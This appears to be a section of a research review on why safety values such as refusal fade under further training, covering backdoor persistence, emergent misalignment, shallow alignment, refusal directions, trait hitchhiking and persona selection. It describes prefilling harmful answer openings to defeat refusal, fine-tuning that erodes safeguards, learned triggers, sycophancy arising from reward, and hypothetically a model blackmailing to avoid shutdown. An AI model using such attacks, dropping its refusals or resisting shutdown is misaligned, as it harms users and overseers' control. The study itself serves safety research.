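If no example in later training contains a backdoor's trigger, the model never shows the backdoor behaviour during that training, so nothing corrects the behaviour directly. Ordinary values come up much more often, since each example of a helpful reply shows the model how to treat a user. A backdoor may therefore survive because later training never triggers it, rather than because it is hard to remove.

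In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) gave models several harmless backdoors, such as switching to French or writing in capitals when a trigger appeared. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, further training on ordinary text did not weaken the backdoors. The researchers then inserted one trigger into 1% of the texts, each followed by its normal continuation, so that the model learned to ignore it. Twenty training steps, covering about 20,000 texts of which about 200 contained the trigger, were enough to remove that backdoor.

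Removing one backdoor often weakened others. Training the model to ignore the German trigger also suppressed the French one, though backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds. Every trigger consisted of three unusual words, so the model may have learned to ignore all phrases of that form. Whatever the cause, training can indirectly correct a behaviour even if its trigger never appears, which may help explain why pirate training and ordinary coding data weakened other backdoors.

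The same problem can arise when nobody has planted a backdoor. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code to produce emergent misalignment, then fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples of good answers in ordinary chat. Misalignment on standard questions fell almost to zero. When the prompt also asked for the answer in the form of Python code, a format that resembled the earlier training, the rate was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%.

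The gap was much larger when the researchers mixed the two kinds of data instead of using them in sequence. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when the prompt resembled the code, and less than 0.4% of the time otherwise. The model had in effect learned a trigger that nobody designed, and tests without prompts like these would miss it. This is a reason for caution about the rapid recoveries from emergent misalignment that Wang and colleagues reported.

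Backdoor experiments therefore show that a disposition can outlast training, including training meant to remove it. They don't show that honesty or concern for others will last through training that constantly involves those values. They may be a better guide to values that matter only in rare situations, such as when a model could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Months of training on mathematics would seldom include such situations, so the model's disposition, good or bad, could survive largely unchanged.

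## Explanations based on how a behaviour is stored

Refusal can fade within 25 updates on harmless data, while some backdoors still work after thousands. The difference might come from how a model stores a behaviour. Researchers have proposed that a behaviour's persistence depends on how much data the model learned it from, how much of each reply it affects, or how many directions in the model's internal activity it relies on.

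### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares a fine-tuned model to a stretched spring. Pretraining sets the spring's resting position, fine-tuning pulls it away from that position, and further training lets it return. They call this elasticity, and argue for it by treating a model as a program that compresses its training data.

A good compression program gives short codes to likely text and long codes to unlikely text. If a model gives the next token a probability *p*, the ideal code for that token is −log₂ *p* bits long, which is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and three bits for 1/8. A model that predicts a dataset better can therefore compress it into fewer bits. A model of limited size can't capture all its training data perfectly, so Ji and colleagues assume that its predictions reflect a mixture in which each dataset counts in proportion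 to its size.

Their theorem concerns three datasets. *D*₁ is large and stands for pretraining, *D*₂ is much smaller and stands for alignment training, and *D*₃ is smaller still and stands for further training. Let *k* be the size of *D*₁ divided by that of *D*₂, and *l* the size of *D*₃ divided by that of *D*₂. The symbols γ₁ and γ₂ are normalized compression rates, which Ji and colleagues read as measures of how badly the model compresses *D*₁ and *D*₂. When *k* is very large and *l* very small,

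$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

Here *d*/*dl* is the rate of change as the amount of further training grows, and Θ means that the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. The equation means that further training changes the small dataset's compression about *k* times as much as the large one's.

Suppose pretraining used a million texts, alignment 1,000 and further training ten, so that *k* is 1,000 and *l* is 0.01. If further training lengthens the encoding of pretraining text by 0.0001 bits per token, it lengthens the encoding of alignment text by about 0.1 bits per token, taking the constant as 1. A 20-token refusal then takes two more bits to encode, which makes that exact wording a quarter as likely as before. A 20-token passage of pretraining text becomes about 0.1% less likely.

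The main theoretical limitation that Ji and colleagues acknowledge is their assumption that the probabilities of the possible texts in every dataset follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few values are far larger than the rest. They call for studies of the real distribution. The assumption affects the size of the result because the constant in their proof is 1/α², where α controls how quickly the distribution tails off. If α were 3, the factor of 1,000 in the example would fall to about 111.

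The theorem supports Ji and colleagues' claim about relative sizes better than their claim that alignment deteriorates, which depends on the experiments. They define the normalized rate as a constant minus the compression rate, so it rises when compression improves, yet they interpret a rise as damage. The theorem also assumes that the model learned all three datasets together, so it doesn't account for the order of training.

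### Testing the spring

In one experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three base models and saved a copy of each after every third of the data. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers, and later copies on earlier copies' answers. The later copies trained on earlier answers had the lower error in all 27 comparisons, though some gaps were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). This may simply be because the earlier copies' answers were easier to predict.

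Another experiment tested how quickly fine-tuned models revert to their pretrained behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models given more examples in the first round started the second with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The decline slowed as the models approached their pretrained behaviour.

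This effect grew with model size. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger ones declined faster at first and more slowly later. More pretraining had the same effect in TinyLlama, a small open model, when copies saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens were compared. If the trend continued, alignment would become harder to preserve as models grew. However, a larger or better-trained model may learn more from each negative example, which would produce a faster initial decline without any pull from pretraining. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test elasticity systematically across the whole of pretraining and alignment because of the cost.

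Since the negative examples directly opposed the earlier training, these experiments are weak evidence about harmless data. Huang and colleagues taught base models to give safe answers using four datasets, ranging from a single fixed template to answers in many styles. Starting from the same safety rate, models taught with less varied data became unsafe faster, even when the later training used Alpaca, a harmless dataset. Two datasets of the same size can therefore produce values that last for different lengths of time, which the theorem does not predict.

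Elasticity is not specific to values. The theorem does not require *D*₂ to contain moral lessons, and a cheerful tone in film reviews is not a moral value. When Ji and colleagues taught the negative style first, models reverted from it too. Huang and colleagues found that models trained to misbehave also returned quickly to good behaviour.

The theory predicts that a skill taught late from little data will be as fragile as refusal. Padmanabhan and colleagues' results broadly fit this prediction, since the skills that gained most in post-training lost most during training on news articles. The theory also predicts that a value taught early will last only if it was taught from a lot of data. This fits the results of Tice and colleagues, whose most durable values came from the largest set of documents. However, their long training run on harmless data did not produce the return to pretrained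 behaviour that the theory predicts. The theory does not easily explain durable backdoors either, because models learned them from small datasets.

### Refusal in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, which they call shallow alignment. The chat version of Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies to their harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Once a reply starts that way, even a model with no safety training tends to continue with a refusal. When the researchers began the Llama 2 base model's replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

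To measure depth, they took 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and compared the chat and base models' predictions at each position in the answer. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where *v* runs over the possible next tokens, and *p*(*v*) and *q*(*v*) are the probabilities that the chat and base models give to each. It is zero when the predictions are identical. In both Llama and Gemma, it was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. The chat model was therefore very unlikely to begin a harmful answer, but once someone had begun one for it, it continued much as the base model would. With the first five tokens of a harmful answer already in place, Llama 2 gave a harmful reply 42.1% of the time.

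Ordinary safety training gives a model little reason to learn more than how to open with a refusal. People who write example answers do not start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse. In RL, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely corrects what would follow one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the problem to a more general tendency of language models to stay consistent with what they have already written.

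The account may also explain why harmless training weakens refusal so quickly. Chat models learn to open ordinary replies with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the answers in a specialist dataset usually start without them. The first tokens therefore produce the largest updates, and Qi and colleagues suggest that these updates also disturb the openings of refusals. In one training run on conversation summaries, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first ten updates and had reached only 25.5% after more than 600. Guo and colleagues similarly found that 100 harmless examples weakened refusal about as much as 5,000 did.

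### Training refusal to go deeper

If shallowness is the problem, deeper refusal should last longer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 to refuse 256 harmful requests. The example replies often began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. To preserve the model's other behaviour, they mixed in its own answers to ordinary requests. After this training, starting the reply with five harmful tokens led the model to give a harmful answer 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. Its score on a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

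They then fine-tuned both the original and the deepened model on new data. The table shows attack success rates afterwards, with and without a warm-up that gradually increases the size of the updates over the first ten steps.

| Later training | Original (%) | Original, warm-up (%) | Deepened (%) | Deepened, warm-up (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9 | 89.4 | 55.2 | 51.5 |
| Conversation summaries | 23.4 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
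| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The deepened model kept more of its refusal in every case and learned the harmless tasks about equally well. But it had also received extra safety training, and there was no comparison model trained on the same number of ordinary refusals. Guo and colleagues found that extra refusal training alone gave little lasting protection, which makes depth a more plausible cause, but they used different models and settings.

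For the original model, a warm-up prevented most of the loss of refusal caused by training on summaries and database queries, without changing how deep its refusal went. A few oversized early updates had evidently done much of the damage. When the training examples were harmful, a warm-up alone did nothing, but combining it with a strong penalty for changing the first five tokens of a reply cut the attack success rate from 88.9% to 4.6%. This is good evidence that the opening of a reply matters.

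*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open a model's turn into the middle of harmful replies and examined the model's internal activity there. Signs that the model recognised the harm grew clearer the further the reply had gone. A model's recognition of harm may therefore run deeper than its tendency to refuse.

The depth of refusal also depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared how strongly standard DPO and a version that trained in stages suppressed unsafe tokens. The staged version suppressed them about three times as much in total. Between token positions 20 and 100, average suppression on the paper's scale was 3.3 for the standard version and 9.0 for the staged one, so the standard version still had some effect beyond the opening.

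*ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess each request before deciding how to answer. After this training, the aligned and unaligned versions differed throughout the assessment. The difference was largest near the decision and faded afterwards. The training seems to have moved the crucial point later in the reply, without making every later token equally resistant.

The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the evidence for shallow alignment comes from selected models and settings. That evidence does not establish that post-training changes only style or always leaves the core of a model's reasoning unchanged.

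Shallowness explains the loss of refusal well, but it explains the loss of values in general poorly. A refusal can succeed or fail in its first few words, while honesty or concern for animals may affect every sentence of a reply. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, training for general helpfulness removed about half or more of a model's concern for animals, even though that concern was not confined to the opening of its replies. Teaching a value early should help only if it makes the value affect more of the reply.

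A late skill should be fragile in the same way if it depends on how an answer begins. In Zheng and colleagues' work on spurious forgetting, for example, the models soon failed to produce even the first token of answers they still knew. Mathematical skill might also suffer if a model no longer began its answers with written working, but this account gives no other reason to expect it to fade.

### Directions in a model's internal activity

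The geometric account concerns what happens inside the model before it writes anything. As a model reads text, each of its layers represents what it has read so far as a list of several thousand numbers, which can be treated as a position in a space with that many dimensions. Researchers find a refusal direction by subtracting the average position for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction of this kind mediates refusal in chat models.

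Researchers can test a direction by steering the model along it. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, describe the change as

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where *h* is the original activity, *v* the refusal direction and α the strength of the push. A positive α pushes the model towards refusing and a negative one towards complying. If so much depends on a few directions, further training could weaken refusal by disturbing only a small part of the model's activity.

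*Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked these directions through ordinary instruction training in three models. They drifted in all three, most sharply early in training, such as during the first pass through the data. The paper presents the link between this drift and lost refusal only as a guess.

*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) examined the link more closely, using a refusal cone, which is the set of all combinations of a few refusal directions with no negative coefficients. The researchers took three measurements during standard fine-tuning of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1. Alignment was how closely the model's activity on harmful requests matched the original cone, drift was how far a newly estimated cone had moved from the original, and interference was the share of the change caused by the new task that lay along the refusal directions.

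| Checkpoint | Alignment | Drift | Interference | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 7 |
| 200 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 17 |
| 400 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 41 |

The strongest direction's share of activity within the cone also rose from 31% to 53%, which Asif and Amiri interpret as a sign that refusal had become more brittle. The damage was greatest in the middle and later layers.

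These changes could be side effects of whatever weakened refusal, so the results of protecting the cone are more informative. RefusalGuard leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small modules that edit the model's internal activity, with a penalty for edits along the refusal directions. With the penalty, the attack success rate at checkpoint 1,000 was 12% instead of 41%, and drift was 0.11 instead of 0.31. A stronger penalty lowered attack success to 7%, but the usefulness score was 0.749, compared with 0.781 without any penalty.

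RefusalGuard also worked when the model was trained on harmless medical questions. After ordinary LoRA training, attacks succeeded 33% to 38% of the time on three sets of harmful requests, compared with 4% to 5% with RefusalGuard. Accuracy on the medical questions was 77.5% with RefusalGuard and 79.2% with LoRA, so the model could learn nearly as much medicine while its refusal directions stayed largely in place.

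### Is this more than ordinary forgetting?

Asif and Amiri argue that generic catastrophic forgetting doesn't adequately explain why refusal weakens, because fine-tuning displaces and destabilizes the particular structures that produce refusal. Their results support a specific mechanism for refusal but don't show that other behaviours lack a similar one. Forgetting a skill must also involve some change inside the model, and the paper doesn't track the directions behind an older skill through the same training. It reports scores for general skills only after fine-tuning, so readers can't tell whether those skills faded too.

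In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) found evidence against safety being stored separately in the weights. They identified the most important directions of weight change when five base models became aligned chat models or went through safety training. Updates along these directions were unusually effective for both harmful training and mathematics training, whereas directions specific to safety should have mattered more for harmful training. When models were trained on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers, removing these directions from the updates reduced both harmfulness and mathematical skill.

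They also compared the weight changes from harmful, useful and safety training. The changes from harmful and safety training were never the most similar pair. In tests of internal activity, harmful and helpful requests likewise occupied overlapping regions.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that refusal is stored separately from other behaviours, but it doesn't contradict RefusalGuard's practical results. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for broad directions that would separate safe learning from useful learning. Asif and Amiri protected a few directions chosen for their connection to refusal, with some loss of performance on the new task. Refusal could depend heavily on those directions even if other behaviours use them too.

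Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a theory of why fine-tuning reaches sensitive directions at all. In a model with 8 billion weights, suppose that 1,000 directions of weight change matter for refusal. A random update would have only about one part in eight million of its squared length along those directions, so unrelated training ought to be almost harmless. The researchers argue that training follows a curved path, which can start out avoiding the sensitive directions and then bend into them. For small changes to the weights, the damage to a behaviour is approximately

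$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta$$

where Δθ is the change in the weights and *F* is a matrix recording how strongly the behaviour responds to changes in each direction. If training bends towards the sensitive directions, the distance moved along them grows at least as fast as the square of training time. Damage grows with the square of that distance, so early in training it should grow with at least the fourth power of time. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by at least sixteen.

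The measurements above don't follow that curve. In the RefusalGuard table, attack success had risen by 10 points by checkpoint 200 and by 16 by checkpoint 400. Qi and colleagues found that most of the loss from harmless training came in the first ten updates. These results suggest that large initial updates explain some losses better than a slow bend does. They don't refute the law, which covers only the early part of training and uses a measure of damage other than attack success.

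Springer and colleagues also call the behaviours in their theory "skills", and their examples include medical and factual accuracy. Their mathematics would apply equally to algebra or refusal if each depended on a few sensitive directions. The geometric account therefore predicts that a late skill will be fragile when training has concentrated it in a few such directions. Padmanabhan and colleagues found large losses of late mathematical skill, which is compatible with this prediction, but they did not measure how concentrated the skill was. On the same account, an early value should last if longer training has spread it more widely through the model. Tice and colleagues' results are compatible with this, but their tests covered behaviour and not internal directions.

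How concentrated a value becomes depends partly on how developers teach it. Nguyen and colleagues compared three ways of teaching three base models to refuse: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, ORPO, and training on examples that included reasoning about whether a request was safe. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal peaked in particular layers after the first two kinds of training, but rose gradually across the network after training with reasoning. No method spread refusal widely while also preserving general skills and leaving behaviour that small edits could correct. The comparison did not cover later fine-tuning, so it does not show whether the more widely spread refusal would last longer.

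## Explanations based on what the later training changes

How a model stores a value can't fully explain why the value fades, because the same value can survive one kind of training and not another. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, concern for animals survived supervised training on code but faded during training on general helpfulness, although both runs started from the same weights. Several explanations therefore focus on the later training. They differ on what matters most: the weights it changes, the behaviours it doesn't practise, the traits that happen to accompany reward, or the character its examples imply.

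### Gradient interference

Training reduces a measure of error called the loss. Each update moves the weights a small step in the direction that most reduces the loss on the new task. Gradient interference occurs when that step makes the model worse at something it learned earlier. If η is the size of the step, the loss on the older behaviour changes by approximately

$$-\eta\, g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^2\, g_{\text{new}}^{\top} H\, g_{\text{new}}$$

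where *g*<sub>old</sub> and *g*<sub>new</sub> are the gradients of the two losses and *H* records how sharply the old loss curves in each direction. The term with *g*<sub>old</sub> does damage when the two behaviours need opposite changes to the weights. The term with *H* can do damage even without such a conflict, if the new task moves weights to which the old behaviour is sensitive. It matters most for behaviours the model has learned thoroughly, since their own gradients are close to zero. As with Springer and colleagues' formula, nothing here depends on whether the behaviour is a skill or a value.

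Guo and colleagues found that Llama lost much of its tendency to refuse even when they chose the training examples that conflicted least with refusing. This is evidence that direct conflict isn't the whole explanation, but sensitivity could still account for the loss.

Training on a new task changes a model's weights along the directions that most affect an old behaviour far more than random updates would. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) found that nearly 10% of the update for a new task lay along the 0.06% of directions to which the old task was most sensitive, roughly 160 times the share expected by chance. If refusal also depends on a few sensitive directions, as Springer and colleagues' theory assumes, harmless training could damage it in the same way.

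Interference can also run from values to skills. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) attributes much of the general skill that models lose during safety training to this kind of forgetting. Its remedy uses a small sample of ordinary data to estimate which directions matter for general skills, then removes the part of each safety update that lies along them. If the columns of a matrix *U* are perpendicular unit vectors along those directions, the safety gradient *g* becomes

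$$g - UU^{\top}g$$

Whether later training weakens a skill or a value may therefore depend partly on which one the developers trained first. In most tests of refusal, the model learns the value first and then a skill, which puts the value at risk.

Bach and colleagues argue that training examples with large gradients cause both the loss of refusal and the forgetting of tasks, through the same mechanism. They added up the effects of each training stage on the other tasks in the smaller Qwen3 model. The total was −37.1% with ordinary fine-tuning and −8.5% when they chose examples with moderate gradients, which also protected refusal. A remedy that reduces both problems is consistent with a common cause. However, loss of refusal was a poor predictor of loss of skill across their three models.

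### A skill and a refusal in one small network

An experiment posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026 measured the loss of both a skill and a value in a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The author trained it on an ordinary task and a refusal behaviour, then on an unrelated third task. The value outlasted the skill. Accuracy on the ordinary task fell below 90% within 20 steps, while refusal lasted 210, 300 and 2,000 steps in three runs.

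The author attributes the difference to how deeply the model had learned each behaviour, not to the content of the behaviours. The gradient for refusal had a size of about 0.0002, compared with 0.06 for the skill, which the author takes to mean that the model had learned refusal more deeply. (In shallow alignment, depth instead refers to how much of a reply safety training affects.) A small gradient could also mean that refusal was easier to learn.

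The gap between the model's internal scores for refusing and for complying shrank steadily in every run, halving in about 40 to 150 steps, although the refusals themselves stopped at very different times. A model can therefore pass a refusal test when it is already close to failing it.

In another condition, the third task used a separate vocabulary, which the author expected to reduce interference. Refusal then stopped in only one of three runs, but the skill deteriorated as quickly as before. Overlap in vocabulary was a poor guide to how much training on one task would damage another.

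The three runs of the toy model differed by little more than numerical noise, yet refusal lasted almost ten times as long in one as in another, so they can't be used to estimate a typical duration. The experiment also used only one skill and one artificial refusal rule, so it can't separate the effect of how deeply something was learned from the effect of what was learned. That would also require testing the reverse case, a deeply learned skill alongside a weakly learned refusal. The result is a counterexample to the claim that values must fade first, but it doesn't show what usually happens in a chatbot.

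### Rehearsal

Further training also gives a model practice at some of what it already knows. A model learning mathematics from worked solutions still has to read questions, follow arguments and write sentences, but its training examples seldom include requests it should refuse. This difference in practice may explain why skills persist while refusal fades. Developers can deliberately provide such practice by mixing old material into new training, which is called rehearsal or replay. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) traces the technique to a 1995 paper by Robins.

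In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a model with two million weights to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, one task after another. Without rehearsal, its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed each time it learned a new one. In another run, the model practised on examples of the old tasks generated by a frozen copy of itself, and it did not forget them. Skills, like values, can therefore be lost without practice.

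Practice does not always help, though. The researchers also taught a Llama chat model with a billion weights to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and its scores on science and general knowledge fell. A penalty for changing its predictions on general text almost eliminated this decline. But when they instead trained it to predict general text from another developer's collection, it forgot more than it did with no practice on general text. This is a problem for the idea that mathematics training preserves language skills just by using them, because here the skills were protected by keeping the model close to its own earlier predictions.

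A model's capacity also limits how much it can learn without forgetting. A very small model that had already seen 17,000 tokens per weight could not improve its Spanish without losing some of its English, even with the penalty, but a model that had seen only 20 tokens per weight could.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) ran the most direct test for refusal in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned chat versions of Mistral and Llama 3 on code, German summaries and science questions, one after another and in different orders. At each stage they mixed 500 safety examples into 5,000 task examples. The safety examples included 350 harmful requests paired with refusals and 150 harmless requests that looked harmful, paired with helpful answers.

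Learning from the safety examples could be switched on or off. In the control condition, the examples were in the data but did not affect the updates. Other models learned to give the supplied answers, to match the original model's predictions on them, or both. The table shows averages over three task orders. Over-refusal was measured on a set of harmless requests.

| Use of the safety examples | Mistral: attack success (%) | Mistral: over-refusal (%) | Llama: attack success (%) | Llama: over-refusal (%) |
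|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no further training | 52.1 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Present but switched off | 71.2 | 2.5 | 41.7 | 3.5 |
| Learn the supplied answers | 1.0 | 28.0 | 1.2 | 24.9 |
| Match the original model | 46.7 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 1.4 | 10.5 |

Training each model to match its original version preserved its refusal behavior without greatly strengthening it. Llama finished almost where it had started on both measures, and Mistral still complied with nearly half of harmful requests, about as many as before. Training on the supplied answers made both models refuse far more than they originally did, including many harmless requests, so it mostly taught new refusal behavior.

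Training on the supplied answers also seems to have changed how Llama refuses. Removing the refusal direction from the model's internal activity eliminated 71% of refusals after the matching method, but only 6% after training on the supplied answers. A developer who mixes refusals into the training data may therefore be replacing the old value with a similar new one.

This shows that rehearsal can preserve refusal, but not that a lack of rehearsal is why it fades. The models' newest skills also went without practice, yet they held up much better than refusal did. A model that had learned code, for example, then moved on to summaries and science. Without rehearsal, scores on the tasks learned earlier fell by only about two points on average, while Llama's attack success rate rose from 5.8% to 33.5% across all six task orders.

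The difference may be that the three tasks had distinctive formats, so training on one was unlikely to disturb the others, but all of them required the model to answer every request, which could weaken its refusals. Rehearsal also can't be the complete explanation, because some backdoors last for thousands of steps without a single example of their trigger. An unpractised behaviour fades only if something in the later training disturbs it.

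It is also unclear whether practising skills protects values. Shi and colleagues preserved a range of general skills by rehearsing ordinary instructions, but did not test whether this also protected safety behaviour missing from the rehearsed material.

### Trait hitchhiking

In reinforcement learning, a value can also change because of the company it keeps. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how RL can strengthen or weaken a trait that the reward ignores, if the trait tends to occur in high-scoring or low-scoring outputs. They show that the change follows the Price equation, which George Price developed in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next:

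$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s) + \operatorname{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

Here *s* is an output's score for the trait, and *T* is the average score over everything the model might write. The weight ω is an output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when outputs with more of the trait tend to gain probability. E is an average over the model's outputs before the update, and Δ*s* is any change in an output's score. For a trait visible in the text, Δ*s* is zero, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

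Suppose a model has four possible outputs to a prompt, each with a probability of 25%. Two earn a reward, and one of those two flatters the user. An update then divides all the probability equally between the two rewarded outputs, so ω is 2 for each of them and 0 for the others. With *s* equal to 1 for the flattering output and 0 for the rest, the covariance is

$$\operatorname{E}[\omega s] - \operatorname{E}[\omega]\operatorname{E}[s] = \tfrac{1}{4}(2 \times 1) - (1 \times 0.25) = 0.25$$

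Flattery rises from 25% to 50%, although the reward was not given for flattery. If the flattering output had been one of the two that received no reward, flattery would have fallen to zero. Honesty or caution could spread or disappear in the same way, depending on whether it appeared in the successful outputs.

The researchers tested this with a half-billion-weight Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. In most conditions, the prompt included a user's suggested answer, which was right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the condition. The reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. After 100 updates, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in the final test. Models trained with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no suggestions, showed almost no such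 effect. In every condition, the equation's estimate of the total change was within 3.3 percentage points of the measured change.

They also tracked 15 internal features of a larger Qwen model while it trained on school mathematics. Features that accompanied correct answers at the start generally became stronger, and those that accompanied wrong answers became weaker. Across individual updates, the estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02, where 1 is ideal for both.

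This close match mainly shows that the measurements were accurate. The equation follows from the definitions and would hold for almost any update, whatever caused it. Calculating ω also requires the updated model, so the equation can't forecast what training will do. Soubki and colleagues therefore call it an accounting mechanism. The arithmetic experiment is still informative because the reward was the same throughout, and only the reliability of the suggestions determined whether the model became sycophantic.

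Hitchhiking suggests one reason why skills might outlast values during RL. Developers often reward skills directly, while values strengthen or weaken depending on whether they happen to accompany rewarded behavior. But old skills that aren't directly rewarded can also be strengthened or weakened in this way.

### The persona selection model

Interference and hitchhiking concern separate behaviours. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that many behaviours change together because training changes which character the model plays. During pretraining, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of people, fictional characters and machines. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Each further training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like.

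A strict version of the idea is Bayes' rule. For a character *c*, a prompt *x* and an example answer *y*,

$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(c)\,P(y \mid x, c)$$

Marks and colleagues explain inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for the unwanted behavior, by how training examples change the odds of the model playing different characters. In an invented case, a model starts with a 98% chance of playing a careful programmer and a 2% chance of playing a saboteur. Given an ordinary request, the careful programmer would write insecure code 1% of the time, and the saboteur 50% of the time. After one example of insecure code, the two characters are about equally likely (0.98 × 0.01 against 0.02 × 0.50). If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson, both characters would probably have written it, and the example would barely have changed the odds.

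Interference alone gives no reason to expect a model's new behaviour to be coherent. In one example, a model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and said that the United States had 38 states. Damaged knowledge of geography could have produced any wrong number, but 38 fits the period. The persona account can also explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on insecure code leads it to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

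The account also suggests why skills might survive a change in values. Different characters can draw on the same knowledge, so a model could start playing a less honest one without forgetting any mathematics. This fits Hu and colleagues' results, in which training on a little bad medical advice made models less honest but left their mathematics and coding intact. But a change to a less competent character could lower skill scores too.

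The loss of refusal after harmless training is harder to explain this way. A character who refuses to help poisoners would also answer ordinary questions about cooking, so examples of such answers are weak evidence against that character. Interference explains the loss more easily because it doesn't depend on what the examples imply. The rise in narcissism and similar traits that Vennemeyer and colleagues found is also hard to explain this way, since correct mathematics is little evidence of a narcissistic character. Inoculation prompting protected only refusal in their tests, which suggests that the loss of refusal and the rise in these traits had different causes.

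Marks and colleagues consider the strict Bayesian version of the character explanation somewhat too strong, partly because post-training creates some internal features that the base model lacks. These were fewer than 1% of features in one study, but they often concern refusal. Refusal may therefore be partly new to the model, while honesty and kindness belong to characters the base model had already learned.

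One commenter on *The Persona Selection Model* objected that its supporters could have explained the opposite results equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, the commenter argued, so if training on it had left models well behaved, supporters could have counted that as a success too. A co-author replied that the code in the original experiment looked deliberately harmful, and that the result with bird names would be hard to reinterpret. The commenter largely conceded the point about birds but still wanted predictions made in advance.

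### Observations that would separate the accounts

These explanations are compatible, since interference between particular weights might change a model's character. But they are different reasons for the loss of a value, and experiments could test them separately.

| Experiment | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|
| Before further training, measure how sensitive several skills and values are to the new task's updates | Interference: the most sensitive behaviours fade first, whether they are skills or values |
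| Rehearse refusal but not an equally recent skill, then do the reverse | Rehearsal: whichever goes unpractised fades |
| In RL, keep the reward the same but change which traits accompany correct answers | Hitchhiking: the traits rise or fall to match |
| Keep the answers the same but change what the prompts imply about the writer | Persona selection: related traits change together, in the implied direction |

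Some results already bear on the choice between interference and persona selection. The amount of harmful data clearly matters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tested a Qwen model on questions about self-interest with its written reasoning switched off. The model gave aligned answers 82.8% of the time before fine-tuning, 87.8% after training on only harmless examples and 44.8% after training on only harmful ones, so further training alone did not cause the decline. Both explanations fit this result, since more harmful examples would be stronger evidence of a bad character but might also interfere more with the old behaviour.

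A more discriminating test keeps the examples the same and changes which weights can learn from them. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five chat models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject, then measured how far the behaviour spread to others. The two rates followed an approximate rule:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

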